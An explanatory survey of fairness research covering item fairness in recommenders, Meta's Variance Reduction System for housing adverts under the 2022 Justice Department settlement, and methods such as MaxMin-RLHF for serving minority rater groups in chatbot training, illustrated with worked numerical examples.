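Greenwood and colleagues proved that, when two groups of users rank the items in opposite orders, the loss to users from item fairness shrinks as the groups become more equal in size. They therefore advise services to apply item fairness across all users rather than separately within communities of similar users, whose tastes vary less.

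They also built a prototype for arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before publication. It estimated each researcher's interest in 14,307 computer science papers from 2020 by comparing their text with the researcher's own earlier papers. Without item fairness, an average of more than 47% of papers had less than a 0.0001% chance of reaching any user, even when there were as many users as papers.

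The researchers then drew samples of 200 papers and 500 users and gradually raised the guarantee to the worst-off paper. Users lost fairly little until the guarantee reached about 90% of the highest achievable level, after which their losses rose steeply. Neglected papers could therefore get most of the benefit with fairly little loss to users. Groups of users with similar interests lost more than mixed groups, as the theory predicts. These results depend on using text similarity to approximate interest. The similarity scores predicted which papers researchers later cited, but explained only a small part of the variation.

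### When the system misjudges a user's tastes

Item fairness can do more harm to users whose tastes the system doesn't know. For example, suppose a service has three papers and 1,000 users, 200 of them new. The new users have the same range of tastes as the others, but the service cannot tell who likes what, so it gives each of them the average of the known users' utilities:

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 |
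|---|---|---|---|
| 400 known users who prefer paper 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 400 known users who prefer paper 3 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 200 new users (estimated) | 0.475 | 0.1 | 0.475 |

Without item fairness, the service can show each new user paper 1 or paper 3 at random, which gives new users 0.53 of their best result on average. With item fairness, somebody has to see paper 2, which is nobody's favourite. Showing it to a known user gives up a utility of 0.9, but showing it to a new user gives up only an estimated 0.475. The policy that is fairest to the papers therefore always shows paper 2 to new users and shows it to known users 36% of the time. New users get 0.11 of their best result, compared with 0.68 for known users. If everyone's tastes had been known, every user would have got 0.57.

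The price of misestimation is the share of the worst-off user's utility lost to wrong estimates. In this example it is 47% without item fairness and 80% with it. Greenwood and colleagues proved that in settings of this kind the loss need never exceed 50% without item fairness, but can come arbitrarily close to 100% with it. Maximising the worst-off user's utility does not prevent this, because the system uses the same wrong estimates to decide who is worst off.

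In the arXiv prototype, however, item fairness did not worsen the harm on average. The researchers treated a random 10% of users as new and assigned them the average interests of the rest. These users already got such poor results without item fairness that adding it made little difference. The theorem describes a worst case with sharply opposed tastes, so a service should check for the harm but not assume it will usually occur.

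Even with accurate estimates, item fairness can burden some users more than others. Greenwood and colleagues cite work in which the burden fell mainly on people with flexible tastes, since they seem to lose least from an unpopular item. These people would have a reason to pretend their tastes were narrow, much as a patient might misreport her group to get a better prediction from a clinical score.

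Ayiku, Emebo and Osei argue in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) that pushing unfamiliar items also burdens newcomers more. They ran four recommenders on MovieLens and Last.fm data and sorted the resulting lists from least to most varied. At each level of variety, they checked how often a list contained the item the user chose next. A user reached "saturation" at the first increase in variety that did not improve this rate. Users with short histories mostly reached it early, while those with long histories reached it at a wide range of levels.

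This is weak evidence that newcomers dislike unfamiliar items. The users never saw the lists, so their reactions are unknown. The definition also counts no change as saturation. A user with few recorded choices may have no matches at either of the first two levels, so she would appear saturated immediately, whatever her tolerance for novelty. A live experiment that varied the number of unfamiliar items would avoid both problems.

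### Measuring fairness between individual users

Many services don't know their users' age or sex, and a group average can hide large differences within the group. Researchers therefore also measure fairness between individuals, usually on the principle that similar people should be treated similarly. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* that no existing measure for recommenders fully captured this principle. Most compared the quality of users' lists without accounting for whether the users were similar. Another was based on whether similar users received similar items, regardless of whether they liked them.

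Their alternative, Pairwise User unFairness (PUF), calculates the following for each pair of users and takes the average:

similarity of the two users × difference in the quality of their lists

Suppose Ana and Ben have similar histories (a similarity of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1), and Chloe has little in common with either (0.1). If 60% of Ana's and Ben's recommendations are good but only 10% of Chloe's are, PUF is 0.03. If Ben has 10% instead, and Ana and Chloe have 60%, PUF is 0.17, about five times as high. The standard deviation of the three percentages, a common alternative, is the same in both cases.

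Rampisela and colleagues tested PUF with seven recommenders on four datasets of films, music and short videos. In one simulation, they started with good lists for all users and replaced them with useless ones, 10% of users at a time. Unfairness should be greatest when half the users have good lists, then fall as more users have equally bad ones. PUF and the standard deviation followed this pattern, but several other measures either kept rising as quality fell or hardly changed.

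Whether PUF is a better measure depends on what a service owes people with unusual tastes. Rampisela and colleagues argue that someone with very specific tastes can't be compared with someone who watches only popular films, because few items would suit the first person. But a viewer like Chloe, who resembles nobody, then has almost no effect on the score however bad her list is, and collaborative filtering serves such users worst. PUF also allows levelling down. On the short-video data, a recommender with only 0.4% of its suggestions correct had the best PUF score because its lists were poor for nearly everyone. A developer would need to report the quality of the worst lists alongside PUF.

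### How privacy protection changes accuracy and bias

What people watch and listen to can reveal their age, sex or political views, so some developers train recommenders with differential privacy. This technique adds random noise so that any given result would be almost as likely without any one person's data. Lowering a setting called ε adds more noise and strengthens the protection.

Parsarad and Wagner compared two ways of adding the noise, using four recommenders on film ratings from MovieLens and business reviews from Yelp. Local differential privacy randomises each user's recorded likes before training. At ε = 1, for example, a real like has a 73% chance of staying in the data. The other method, DPSGD, adds noise during training and limits how far any single example can change the model.

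Stronger privacy generally reduced accuracy, but the loss varied by model. A neural recommender trained with DPSGD lost less than 10% at an ε of about 1. Two simpler models lost more, especially for users with niche tastes, who received the least accurate recommendations under every model. Weakening the protection restored accuracy mainly for popular items. Accuracy for unpopular items was low at every privacy level, so users with niche tastes had little to regain.

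Strong protection with DPSGD also appeared to reduce popularity bias. Popularity lift fell and was sometimes negative, meaning that recommendations were less popular than the items in users' histories. Parsarad and Wagner attribute the more even exposure to lost accuracy, because the noise makes it harder for a model to distinguish frequently chosen items from rarely chosen ones. Random recommendations also had a negative lift in the 2019 film study. Local differential privacy mostly left popularity bias in place. The experiments don't show which method offers the better trade-off, because the same ε can mean different levels of protection in the two methods.

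## Housing adverts on Facebook and Instagram

Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, choose adverts for each user in a similar way to how film and music services choose what to recommend. Users of those services can also search the catalogue themselves, but someone who never sees an advert for a flat may not know that the flat exists. In the United States, the Fair Housing Act also applies to housing adverts and bans discrimination by race, sex and five other characteristics.

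### How neutral targeting can reach a skewed audience

An advertiser chooses a target audience, and Meta's software then decides which members of that audience see the advert. When a user scrolls to an advertising slot, all the adverts aimed at people like her compete in an auction. Basileal Imana and colleagues give the formula in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*:

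total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely this user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. The quality score depends partly on how people have reacted to the advert, for instance by hiding it. The advert with the highest total wins the slot.

Suppose a landlord bids $2 per click, the advert's quality score is 0.01, and the model predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click. The advert's total value is 2 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.07 for a man and 0.05 for a woman. If the best rival advert has a total value of 0.06 for everyone, the landlord's advert wins every auction for men and loses every auction for women. In practice the best rival's value varies between auctions, so the result is rarely this extreme, but a difference of one percentage point in predicted click rates can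 still strongly affect who sees an advert.

The audience can be skewed even if men and women are equally likely to click. If the landlord's advert is worth 0.07 for everyone, but rival adverts are worth 0.06 for men and 0.08 for women, only men will see it. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) cites a study by Lambrecht and Tucker that found this pattern in adverts for science and technology careers. The advertiser wanted to reach both sexes, but more men saw the adverts because women cost more to reach.

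Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, showed that Facebook's delivery system itself skewed audiences. They ran pairs of adverts under matched conditions, so that targeting could not explain differences between their audiences. An advert's content and budget both affected who saw it. Real adverts for jobs and housing reached audiences skewed by gender and race despite neutral targeting. Corpus and Koenecke quote the example of bodybuilding adverts, which went to an audience that was more than 80% male.

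### The 2022 settlement

By then Meta had begun to restrict targeting. Under a 2019 settlement with civil rights organisations, it stopped housing, employment and credit advertisers from choosing an audience by age, gender or ZIP code (the US postcode). It also replaced a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers with one that did not use any of the three. Imana and colleagues cite a 2022 audit that found demographic bias in the replacement too, as one would expect if other data about users acted as proxies.

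In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and announced a settlement the same day. According to the department's summary of the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Meta had to pay a penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed. It also had to stop using the replacement tool and build a system to reduce disparities in the delivery of housing adverts. Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica the settlement showed that removing algorithmic bias had always been feasible and only required the will to do it.

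Meta launched its new Variance Reduction System (VRS) in January 2023. According to Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Meta extended the VRS to US employment and credit adverts later that year, although the settlement did not require it to. The lawsuit had alleged discrimination on all seven characteristics in the Act, but the agreed targets covered only sex and estimated race or ethnicity.

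### What the system measures

The VRS compares the people who see an advert with the people who could have seen it. Its eligible audience consists of users who match the advertiser's targeting and have seen at least one advert of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. Each showing of an advert is an impression. For each group, such as women, the system calculates

eligible ratio = impressions of all adverts among the group's eligible members / impressions of all adverts among the whole eligible audience

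delivery ratio = impressions of this advert in the group / all impressions of this advert

The variance, which is not the statistical quantity of the same name, is half the sum of the gaps between the two ratios:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose the eligible ratios are 50% for men and 50% for women, but men receive 40% of the advert's impressions and women 60%. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. For race, the sum covers four groups: Black, Hispanic, White and everyone else.

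The eligible ratio gives more weight to people who use Meta's platforms more. If an audience has 1,000 women who each saw 60 adverts in the past month and 1,000 men who each saw 40, women's eligible ratio is 60%, not 50%. An advert shown equally to men and women would then have a variance of 0.1.

Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, relate this goal to the usual fairness measures. The goal resembles equal opportunity if users who match an advert's targeting count as qualified to see it, and is closer to demographic parity if targeting only roughly describes who might be interested. Neither version accounts for how interested each group is.

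A U.S. Department of Justice (2023) letter to the court set out the share of housing adverts that had to stay within each limit by the end of 2023:

| Maximum variance | Adverts with 1,000 or more impressions | Adverts with 300 or more impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% | 91.7% | 90.2% |
| Gender, 5% | 84.5% | 78.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 56.8% |

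A 10% limit can be very loose for a small group. If Black users have an eligible ratio of 10% and receive none of an advert's impressions, while the other groups' shares rise to make up the difference, the variance is exactly 10% and the advert passes.

An advert can also pass separate checks on gender and race while missing people with a particular combination of the two. Suppose Black women, Black men, White women and White men each make up a quarter of the eligible audience, and Meta shows an advert only to Black men and White women, in equal numbers. The variance is zero for both gender and race, but no Black women see the advert. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, criticises the VRS for ignoring such combinations, as well as traits such as disability and national origin.

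### Estimating race from a surname and a postcode

Most users tell Meta their gender, but Meta does not ask US users for their race. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method from the RAND Corporation. BISG combines US census data on the racial make-up of people who share the user's surname and of the area where the user lives. For example, if half the people with a surname are Black and half are White, and Black Americans are three times as likely as White Americans to live in the user's ZIP code, the estimate is 75% Black and 25% White.

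Meta then assigns each user to the most likely group if its probability is at least 50%, which can produce many errors. If 100 users each have a 60% chance of being White and a 40% chance of being Black, Meta counts them all as White, although about 40 are probably Black. Such errors mix the groups together, so a real difference in delivery can look smaller than it is. Imana and colleagues recommend methods that account for the uncertainty. The reviewer who checks Meta's compliance considered the 50% threshold reasonable because it is common practice, but acknowledged that it may affect the measured variance.

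### How the system changes an auction

The VRS corrects an advert's audience while the advert is running. After every k impressions, it counts how many went to each group, adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy, and compares the results with the eligible ratios. At the next auction, a trained model receives the direction of each gap and a numerical summary of the user's past activity. It predicts whether showing the advert to this user would reduce the gaps, and the system multiplies the advertiser's bid by a factor based on that prediction.

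In the landlord's auction, a multiplier of 1.5 would raise the advert's value for a woman from 0.05 to 1.5 × 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.07, enough to beat the rival at 0.06. A multiplier of 0.5 would lower its value for a man from 0.07 to 0.04, so it would lose. Timmaraju and colleagues, who work at Meta, set the upward multiplier high enough to have put a housing advert at the top in about 40% of past auctions, and the downward multiplier low enough to have put it at the bottom in about 85%. The system uses separate models for gender and race, and raises a bid only when both models output an increase. It therefore doesn't raise the bid for a user who would improve the balance by gender but worsen it by race.

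The models do not receive the user's own gender or estimated race. They use a summary of the user based on data such as past clicks, after Meta's engineers have removed inputs that directly contain or derive from these traits. But the correction can work only if the summary still carries some information about gender and race, since otherwise the models could not tell which users would reduce a gap. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) acknowledges that the summaries probably correlate with demographic traits, so the system relies on proxies for those traits even though proxies helped to create the skew.

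Privacy protection limits how quickly the system can respond. In Meta's example, the system measures after every 15 impressions, so an advert with 15,000 impressions gets 1,000 rounds of correction but one with 150 gets only 10. More frequent measurement would help adverts with few impressions, but each count would cover fewer people and reveal more about them.

Timmaraju and colleagues tested the system for two weeks on live adverts. When it could only raise bids, it reduced the share of adverts outside the 10% limit by 54% for gender and 30% for race. Allowing it to lower bids as well increased these reductions to 76% and 54%, but lowering bids can take impressions away from one group without giving any to another.

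### An outside test of 36 pairs of adverts

An external reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, confirmed in 2023 that Meta had met the targets. However, Meta pays the reviewer and proposes who it should be, subject to the Justice Department's consent. The reviewer works from totals that Meta supplies, so it can check Meta's arithmetic, but it runs no adverts of its own and receives no information about costs.

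Imana and colleagues carried out the first independent test. They ran each advert twice, once with the VRS and once without, on a budget of $20 for 24 hours each time. The adverts were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. Meta applies the VRS to any advert that the advertiser labels as housing, so the researchers gave one copy of each advert that label. They did not use real housing adverts because Meta requires advertisers to label those, which would have left no copy without the VRS. Six adverts, two traits and three audiences gave 36 pairs.

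Meta doesn't report the race of the people who see an advert, so the researchers built audiences from North Carolina's public voter records, which include race. They took Black voters from some media regions and White voters from others, then inferred viewers' race from the region Meta reported for each impression.

The correction worked as the settlement intended. Without the VRS, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by gender had less room to improve, because it was already below 5% for 15 of the 18 uncorrected adverts.

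Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the corrected adverts. This is partly circular, since consistent delivery would look accurate even if it were consistently wrong. But a separate check supports the estimate. Among the people on the researchers' lists whom Meta could match to real accounts, about 43% were Black, close to the 42% average in the corrected adverts.

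In this test, the corrected adverts reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the average cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. Meta had said that changing the multiplier does not necessarily change what an advertiser pays, because the price also depends on rival adverts and other factors. That may still be true of a single auction.

The VRS may not account for the whole increase. Meta says that it also removes inputs linked to protected traits from the models that deliver housing adverts. If the housing label also switched on those models, less accurate predictions could have raised costs even if the bids hadn't changed. The two copies also ran on separate audiences, to stop them competing with each other, so they may have faced different rivals. Repeating each comparison on three audiences reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

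The researchers also used the hair product advert to test Meta's voluntary extension of the VRS to employment and credit. Black users made up 60% to 65% of the advert's audience without the VRS, 43% to 44% when the researchers labelled it as housing, and 55% to 60% when they labelled it as employment or credit. For this advert, the correction was much weaker under the employment and credit labels, and the variance stayed above the 10% limit for housing. The settlement set no targets for employment or credit.

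### How an advert can meet the targets without reaching more people

The variance depends only on how an advert's impressions are divided, so an advert can pass even if its total falls. Suppose an advert has 600 impressions among men and 400 among women, and the eligible ratios are equal. Cutting the men's impressions to 400 reduces the variance from 0.1 to zero, but no more women see the advert. The targets do not prevent this levelling down. In the hair product test, the VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups in four of the six comparisons.

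Variance is calculated from impressions, so repeated showings can also hide a difference in how many men and women see an advert. Suppose the eligible audience is half men and half women, and Meta shows an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Each sex receives half the impressions, so the variance is zero, although 100 times as many men as women saw the advert. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see an advert. They also suggest requiring that a correction not reduce an advert's total impressions. Both changes would be needed, because Meta could also equalise reach by showing an advert to fewer people.

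The targets also give small and large adverts equal weight, so Meta could leave the largest adverts uncorrected. Imana and colleagues used about 33,000 political adverts to estimate how much this might matter, assuming that spending on housing adverts follows a similar pattern. The largest 19% of those adverts accounted for 78.9% of the impressions. The target for race lets 19% of adverts exceed the 10% limit, so Meta could in principle meet it while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers did not show that Meta does this, but they recommend separate targets for large and small adverts, which would prevent it.

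Meta also objects that the eligible audience may be the wrong baseline for the targets. If one group is much less interested in a type of job, showing the advert equally to everyone may displace adverts for jobs that the group's members would prefer. Meta compares this with employment law, which takes qualifications into account when comparing outcomes. But Meta accepts that past injustice can shape people's interests. For example, women who have seen few female physicists may be less drawn to careers in physics. A baseline adjusted for predicted interest would leave that pattern in place.

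Meta also warns that advertisers may move to platforms without such a correction. The higher costs in the outside test make this more plausible, although Imana and colleagues argue that the platform could cover part of the cost.

### Splitting the budget between groups

Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler correction. They divided a $20 budget equally between four campaigns, aimed at Black women, Black men, White women and White men, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign under the VRS. In 36 comparisons with the same six adverts, the split budget reached more people from every group in the vast majority of cases, so it cost less per person reached.

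This shows that there are cheaper ways to balance an audience than the VRS. It doesn't show whether balancing adds to the cost of an advert, because the comparison did not include an uncorrected advert. Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal delivery. If it costs $10 to show an advert 1,000 times to men and $12.50 to show it 1,000 times to women, spending $5 on each group buys 500 impressions among men and 400 among women. Equalising delivery requires moving money towards women as the prices become known.

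A landlord could not easily split a budget in this way. According to Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a guide for developers updated in May 2026, housing advertisers may not choose an audience by gender or set different bids for different users. Most advertisers would not know their audience's race either. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split the budget for the advertiser, using the same gender data and race estimates as the VRS. Meta already offers tools that divide an advertiser's budget automatically.

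### After the settlement's term

According to the Justice Department's 2023 letter, the settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless it has been extended, it no longer requires Meta to run the VRS, meet the targets or pay for an external reviewer. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but it does not set a variance limit or prescribe a method of correction.

Meta's targeting rules remained in force after that date. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' terms, recorded on 9 July 2026 that advertisers in the United States still had to declare housing adverts and accept restricted targeting. Under the May 2026 guide, the audience for a housing advert must generally include all genders and adults of all ages, and any area targeted around a chosen place must have a radius of at least 15 miles. These rules restrict advertisers' choices, not Meta's auction, so they are not evidence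 that the VRS is still running.

### Correcting a skew when some users' traits are unknown

Both the VRS and budget splitting require knowing or guessing which group each person belongs to. Corpus and Koenecke studied what happens when a platform cannot classify some users. They worked with a US state agency that used Google Search adverts to promote advice and grants for people starting businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally. Google labels users as male, female or unknown, and it does not let advertisers target the unknown group on its own.

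Leaving these users out would exclude some of the people a public service most needs to reach. Corpus and Koenecke cite evidence that users without a label are more likely to have a low income or a non-binary gender identity. They therefore ran simultaneous campaigns for women and men, and included the unlabelled users in each campaign in turn. Each sex had half the budget.

In the agency's original campaign to maximise clicks, men received 55.0% of the impressions among users with a known gender. The table compares this with the new campaigns:

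| Target audience | Men's share of spending | Men's share of impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone (original campaign) | 56.3% | 55.0% |
| One gender plus unknown users | 53.2% | 54.7% |
| One gender only | 49.9% | 52.2% |

Including the unknown users almost eliminated the improvement in impressions. The 99% confidence interval for the 54.7% figure runs from 53.3% to 56.1%, so the data are compatible with no change. Targeting one gender at a time had a clearer effect, but men still received more than half of the impressions because women cost more to reach. In a second campaign, which aimed for useful website visits instead of clicks, men's share was originally 48.6%. It rose to 49.4% with unknown users included, but to 52.6% when each campaign targeted only one gender.

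Narrower targeting also cost more. The price of 1,000 impressions was lowest for the original campaigns, higher for campaigns targeting one gender plus unknown users, and highest for those targeting one gender only. Budget splitting was cheaper than the VRS on Meta, but on Google it cost more than leaving the skew uncorrected. The comparison is limited because the original campaigns ran for 31 weeks in 2024 and the new ones for six weeks in early 2025, when demand and prices may have been different.

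Collecting more data would make these corrections more accurate but also give platforms sensitive information that they could misuse or leak. Meta says it did not collect or store individual users' race, on the advice of privacy and civil rights experts, and that this limited which corrections it could build. It adds that the obstacles are greater where strict data protection law gives no clear legal basis for using such data to measure fairness.

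The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the provider of a high-risk AI system to process specially protected data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other organisations, and delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

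The Act's 2024 list of high-risk uses includes placing targeted job adverts but does not mention housing adverts. Where the law permits the use of ethnicity data, a platform still has to obtain it. BISG relies on US census figures for surnames and neighbourhoods, so a European platform would need equivalent statistics for each country or have to ask its users.

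## Chatbots trained on the preferences of a majority

A chatbot's developer often can't tell whose tastes its answers suit, whereas a platform can count how many men and women see an advert. Much of a chatbot's manner comes from raters who compare its answers during training. Standard training pools their choices as if one person had made them all, so when raters disagree, the chatbot learns to give the answers most of them prefer, which may not suit the others.

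### From preference pairs to a tuned chatbot

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which all the leading laboratories use, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). RLHF starts with a language model already trained on examples of good answers. The model writes two answers to a request, and a rater chooses between them. The two answers and the choice make up a preference pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows a real pair, in which someone asked who was president of South Africa. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had already left office. The rater preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source.

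Developers then train a reward model, which scores answers as the raters would. Most use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the scores r(A) and r(B) of two answers into the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1.1 gives 75%, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

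Finally, developers tune the language model to write answers that score well. They subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which helps to preserve its other abilities:

average reward − β × drift

KL divergence measures the drift, using the same formula that measured the mismatch between a viewer's genres and her recommendations. The best solution multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, and A's reward is 1.05 higher. The tuned model gives A 74% of the time with β = 1 and 98.5% of the time with β = 0.25. With a weak penalty, nearly everyone can therefore get the same answer even if its lead in the ratings is moderate.

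### How pooling hides a minority

Suppose 80% of raters choose A with probability 0.9, and the other 20% choose it with probability 0.1. The pooled probability is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A reward model fits this by scoring A higher than B by ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. It has no information about who is asking, so it scores A higher for everyone, including the fifth of users who would choose B nine times out of ten. Collecting more ratings of the same kind doesn't help, because the pooled data would look the same if every rater chose A 74% of the time.

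Pooling can also result in an answer that is worse on average. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises school pupils on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US award for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. As an invented example, suppose 80% of users have high incomes, other advice is worth 1 to everybody, and advice about the grant is worth 10 to low-income users and nothing to the rest. The grant advice is worth 2 on average, twice as much as the other advice, but 80% of raters choose the other advice, and their comparisons don't record how much the choice matters to each person.

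Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad this can get. They compare the best average utility a chatbot could achieve with what it achieves after training on comparisons, and call the worst-case ratio distortion. In their model, each user values answers between 0 and 1 and chooses A over B with the Bradley-Terry probability for a lead of s × (value of A − value of B). If each user supplies one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

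(s/2) × (eˢ + 1)/(eˢ − 1)

At s = 4, this limit is 2.07, so in the worst case users get less than half the average benefit they could have had. When s is large, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad as this limit, even with no drift penalty, and it can be far worse when the model must stay close to its starting point. In this analysis, DPO, which tunes a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF.

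An alternative called Nash learning meets the limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average. But it protects only the population's average. In the example above, A beats B 74% of the time, so Nash learning would still give everyone A.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved that a single reward model must fit a small, distinctive group badly. With two groups, the pooled probability differs from a group's own by the other group's share multiplied by the difference between the groups. In the example it is off by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the minority and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the majority. Their theorem turns this into a lower bound on the distance between the parameters of the pooled reward model and those of the group's own:

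mismatch ≥ ε(1 − η)/(4D)

Here η is the group's share of the ratings, ε measures how much its preferences differ from the others', and D is the largest size of the numbers the model uses to represent an answer. With two groups, ε is the difference between their preferences, which is 0.8 in the example.

The bound shows that the mismatch can't be zero, but the actual mismatch may be much larger than the bound. Suppose a single number describes each answer, +1 for A and −1 for B, so D is 1. The minority's best parameter is −1.1 and the pooled one is 0.52, so they are 1.62 apart, but the bound guarantees a distance of only 0.16.

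Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy starts by sorting the raters into groups. The developer chooses the number of groups and trains a reward model for each. A program assigns every rater to the reward model that makes that rater's choices most probable, retrains each model on its assigned raters, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The method requires knowing which ratings came from the same person. In the example, sorting raters by a single choice between A and B would put a rater in the wrong group 10% of the time, compared with 2.8% for three independent choices.

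The program then tunes one chatbot with a max-min objective. At each step it calculates the average reward each group would get from the current chatbot, finds the group with the lowest average, and adjusts the chatbot to raise that group's reward, still with a penalty for drift.

In a small test, researchers tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to continue film reviews. The majority group, which made up 80% of the data, preferred positive text, and the minority preferred short text. With a single reward model, GPT-2 wrote positive but long text. With max-min training, it wrote text that was both positive and short.

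The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a chatbot with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated the raters by following written descriptions of different tastes. The sorting program put every rater in the right group after four rounds. The table shows results for one pair of groups. Accuracy is how often a single reward model matched a group's choices, and the win rate is how often GPT-4, judging by that group's taste, chose the tuned chatbot over the original.

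| Training | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group | Win rate, larger group | Win rate, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, groups 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward model, groups 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| One reward model, groups 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Max-min | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

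When one group outnumbered the other, the reward model predicted the smaller group's preferences less accurately than chance, and that group liked the tuned chatbot less than the original. Max-min training gave the smaller group a higher win rate than training with any single reward model did, in this pair of groups and in two others, with little or no loss for the larger group.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of max-min training. Chakraborty and colleagues describe sorting raters from a set with equal numbers in each group, and they report only one max-min result per pair. The fairest comparison is therefore with the 1:1 row, where the gain for the second group was 8 percentage points in this pair and 2 to 3 points in the others. The evaluation used only 50 requests, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

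### One compromise or an answer for each group

Max-min training worked well on the film reviews because a text can be both short and positive. It has much less to offer when groups want opposite things. In the example with answers A and B, centre each group's rewards on zero, so that the majority's are +1.1 for A and −1.1 for B, and the minority's are the reverse. If the chatbot gives A with probability q, the rewards are

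majority: 1.1 × (2q − 1)

minority: −1.1 × (2q − 1)

The minority's reward is negative if q is above one half, and the majority's is negative if q is below it. The max-min solution is therefore to give each answer half the time, so that both groups get 0. Always giving A would produce an average reward of 0.8 × 1.1 − 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.66. Max-min training lowers that average to 0 to raise the minority's reward from −1.1 to 0. This isn't levelling down, because the minority gains, but four people lose for each person who gains.

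Suppose both groups also score another answer, C, at +0.5. The max-min solution is then to give C every time. Pooled training would still rank A first, because A beats C in 55% of pooled comparisons. Max-min training is most useful when an acceptable compromise exists but a majority slightly prefers something else.

If the chatbot can identify which group a user belongs to, it can give A to the majority and B to the minority, and both groups get +1.1. Identifying the group may require collecting data that users would rather withhold. People also belong to several groups at once. With ten overlapping groups, there are up to 1,024 combinations, too many to train a separate model for each.

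*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) avoids this explosion with an algorithm that keeps one mix of answers for each group and blends the mixes of all the groups a user belongs to. Each comparison updates the mix for every group that includes the rater. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, although a small group still requires more data.

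They tested the new algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups based on traits such as age, gender and knowledge of coffee. For each group they divided the average rating of the best single mix by the average rating the group got, so 1 is ideal. The worst group's figure averaged 1.08 with the new algorithm and 1.28 with Nash learning on pooled data. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so learning from the whole population left some group worse off than no learning. The ratings came from real people, but a choice of four coffees is much simpler than the range of answers a chatbot can give.

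### When the minority has few ratings

Even max-min training needs enough ratings from the minority to learn its reward model. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film review test with smaller minorities. Max-min training served the two groups about equally well only when the minority's share was at least about 20%. Below that, the minority's reward model was too inaccurate, so the chatbot was trained to satisfy preferences the group didn't have.

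One remedy assumes that groups have some preferences in common. The reward model learns a set of shared traits, such as correctness or brevity, from everyone's ratings, and each group then gets its own weights on those traits. A small group's ratings have to determine only a few weights, much as a personal speech recogniser starts from a shared model.

They tested this with simulated groups on film reviews and school maths problems. In the maths test, the majority valued short answers, the minority valued detailed step-by-step reasoning, and both gave some weight to correctness. The table shows the minority's average score. A max-min chatbot trained with the true preferences scored 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for maths.

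| Minority share | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared traits | Maths, max-min | Maths, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
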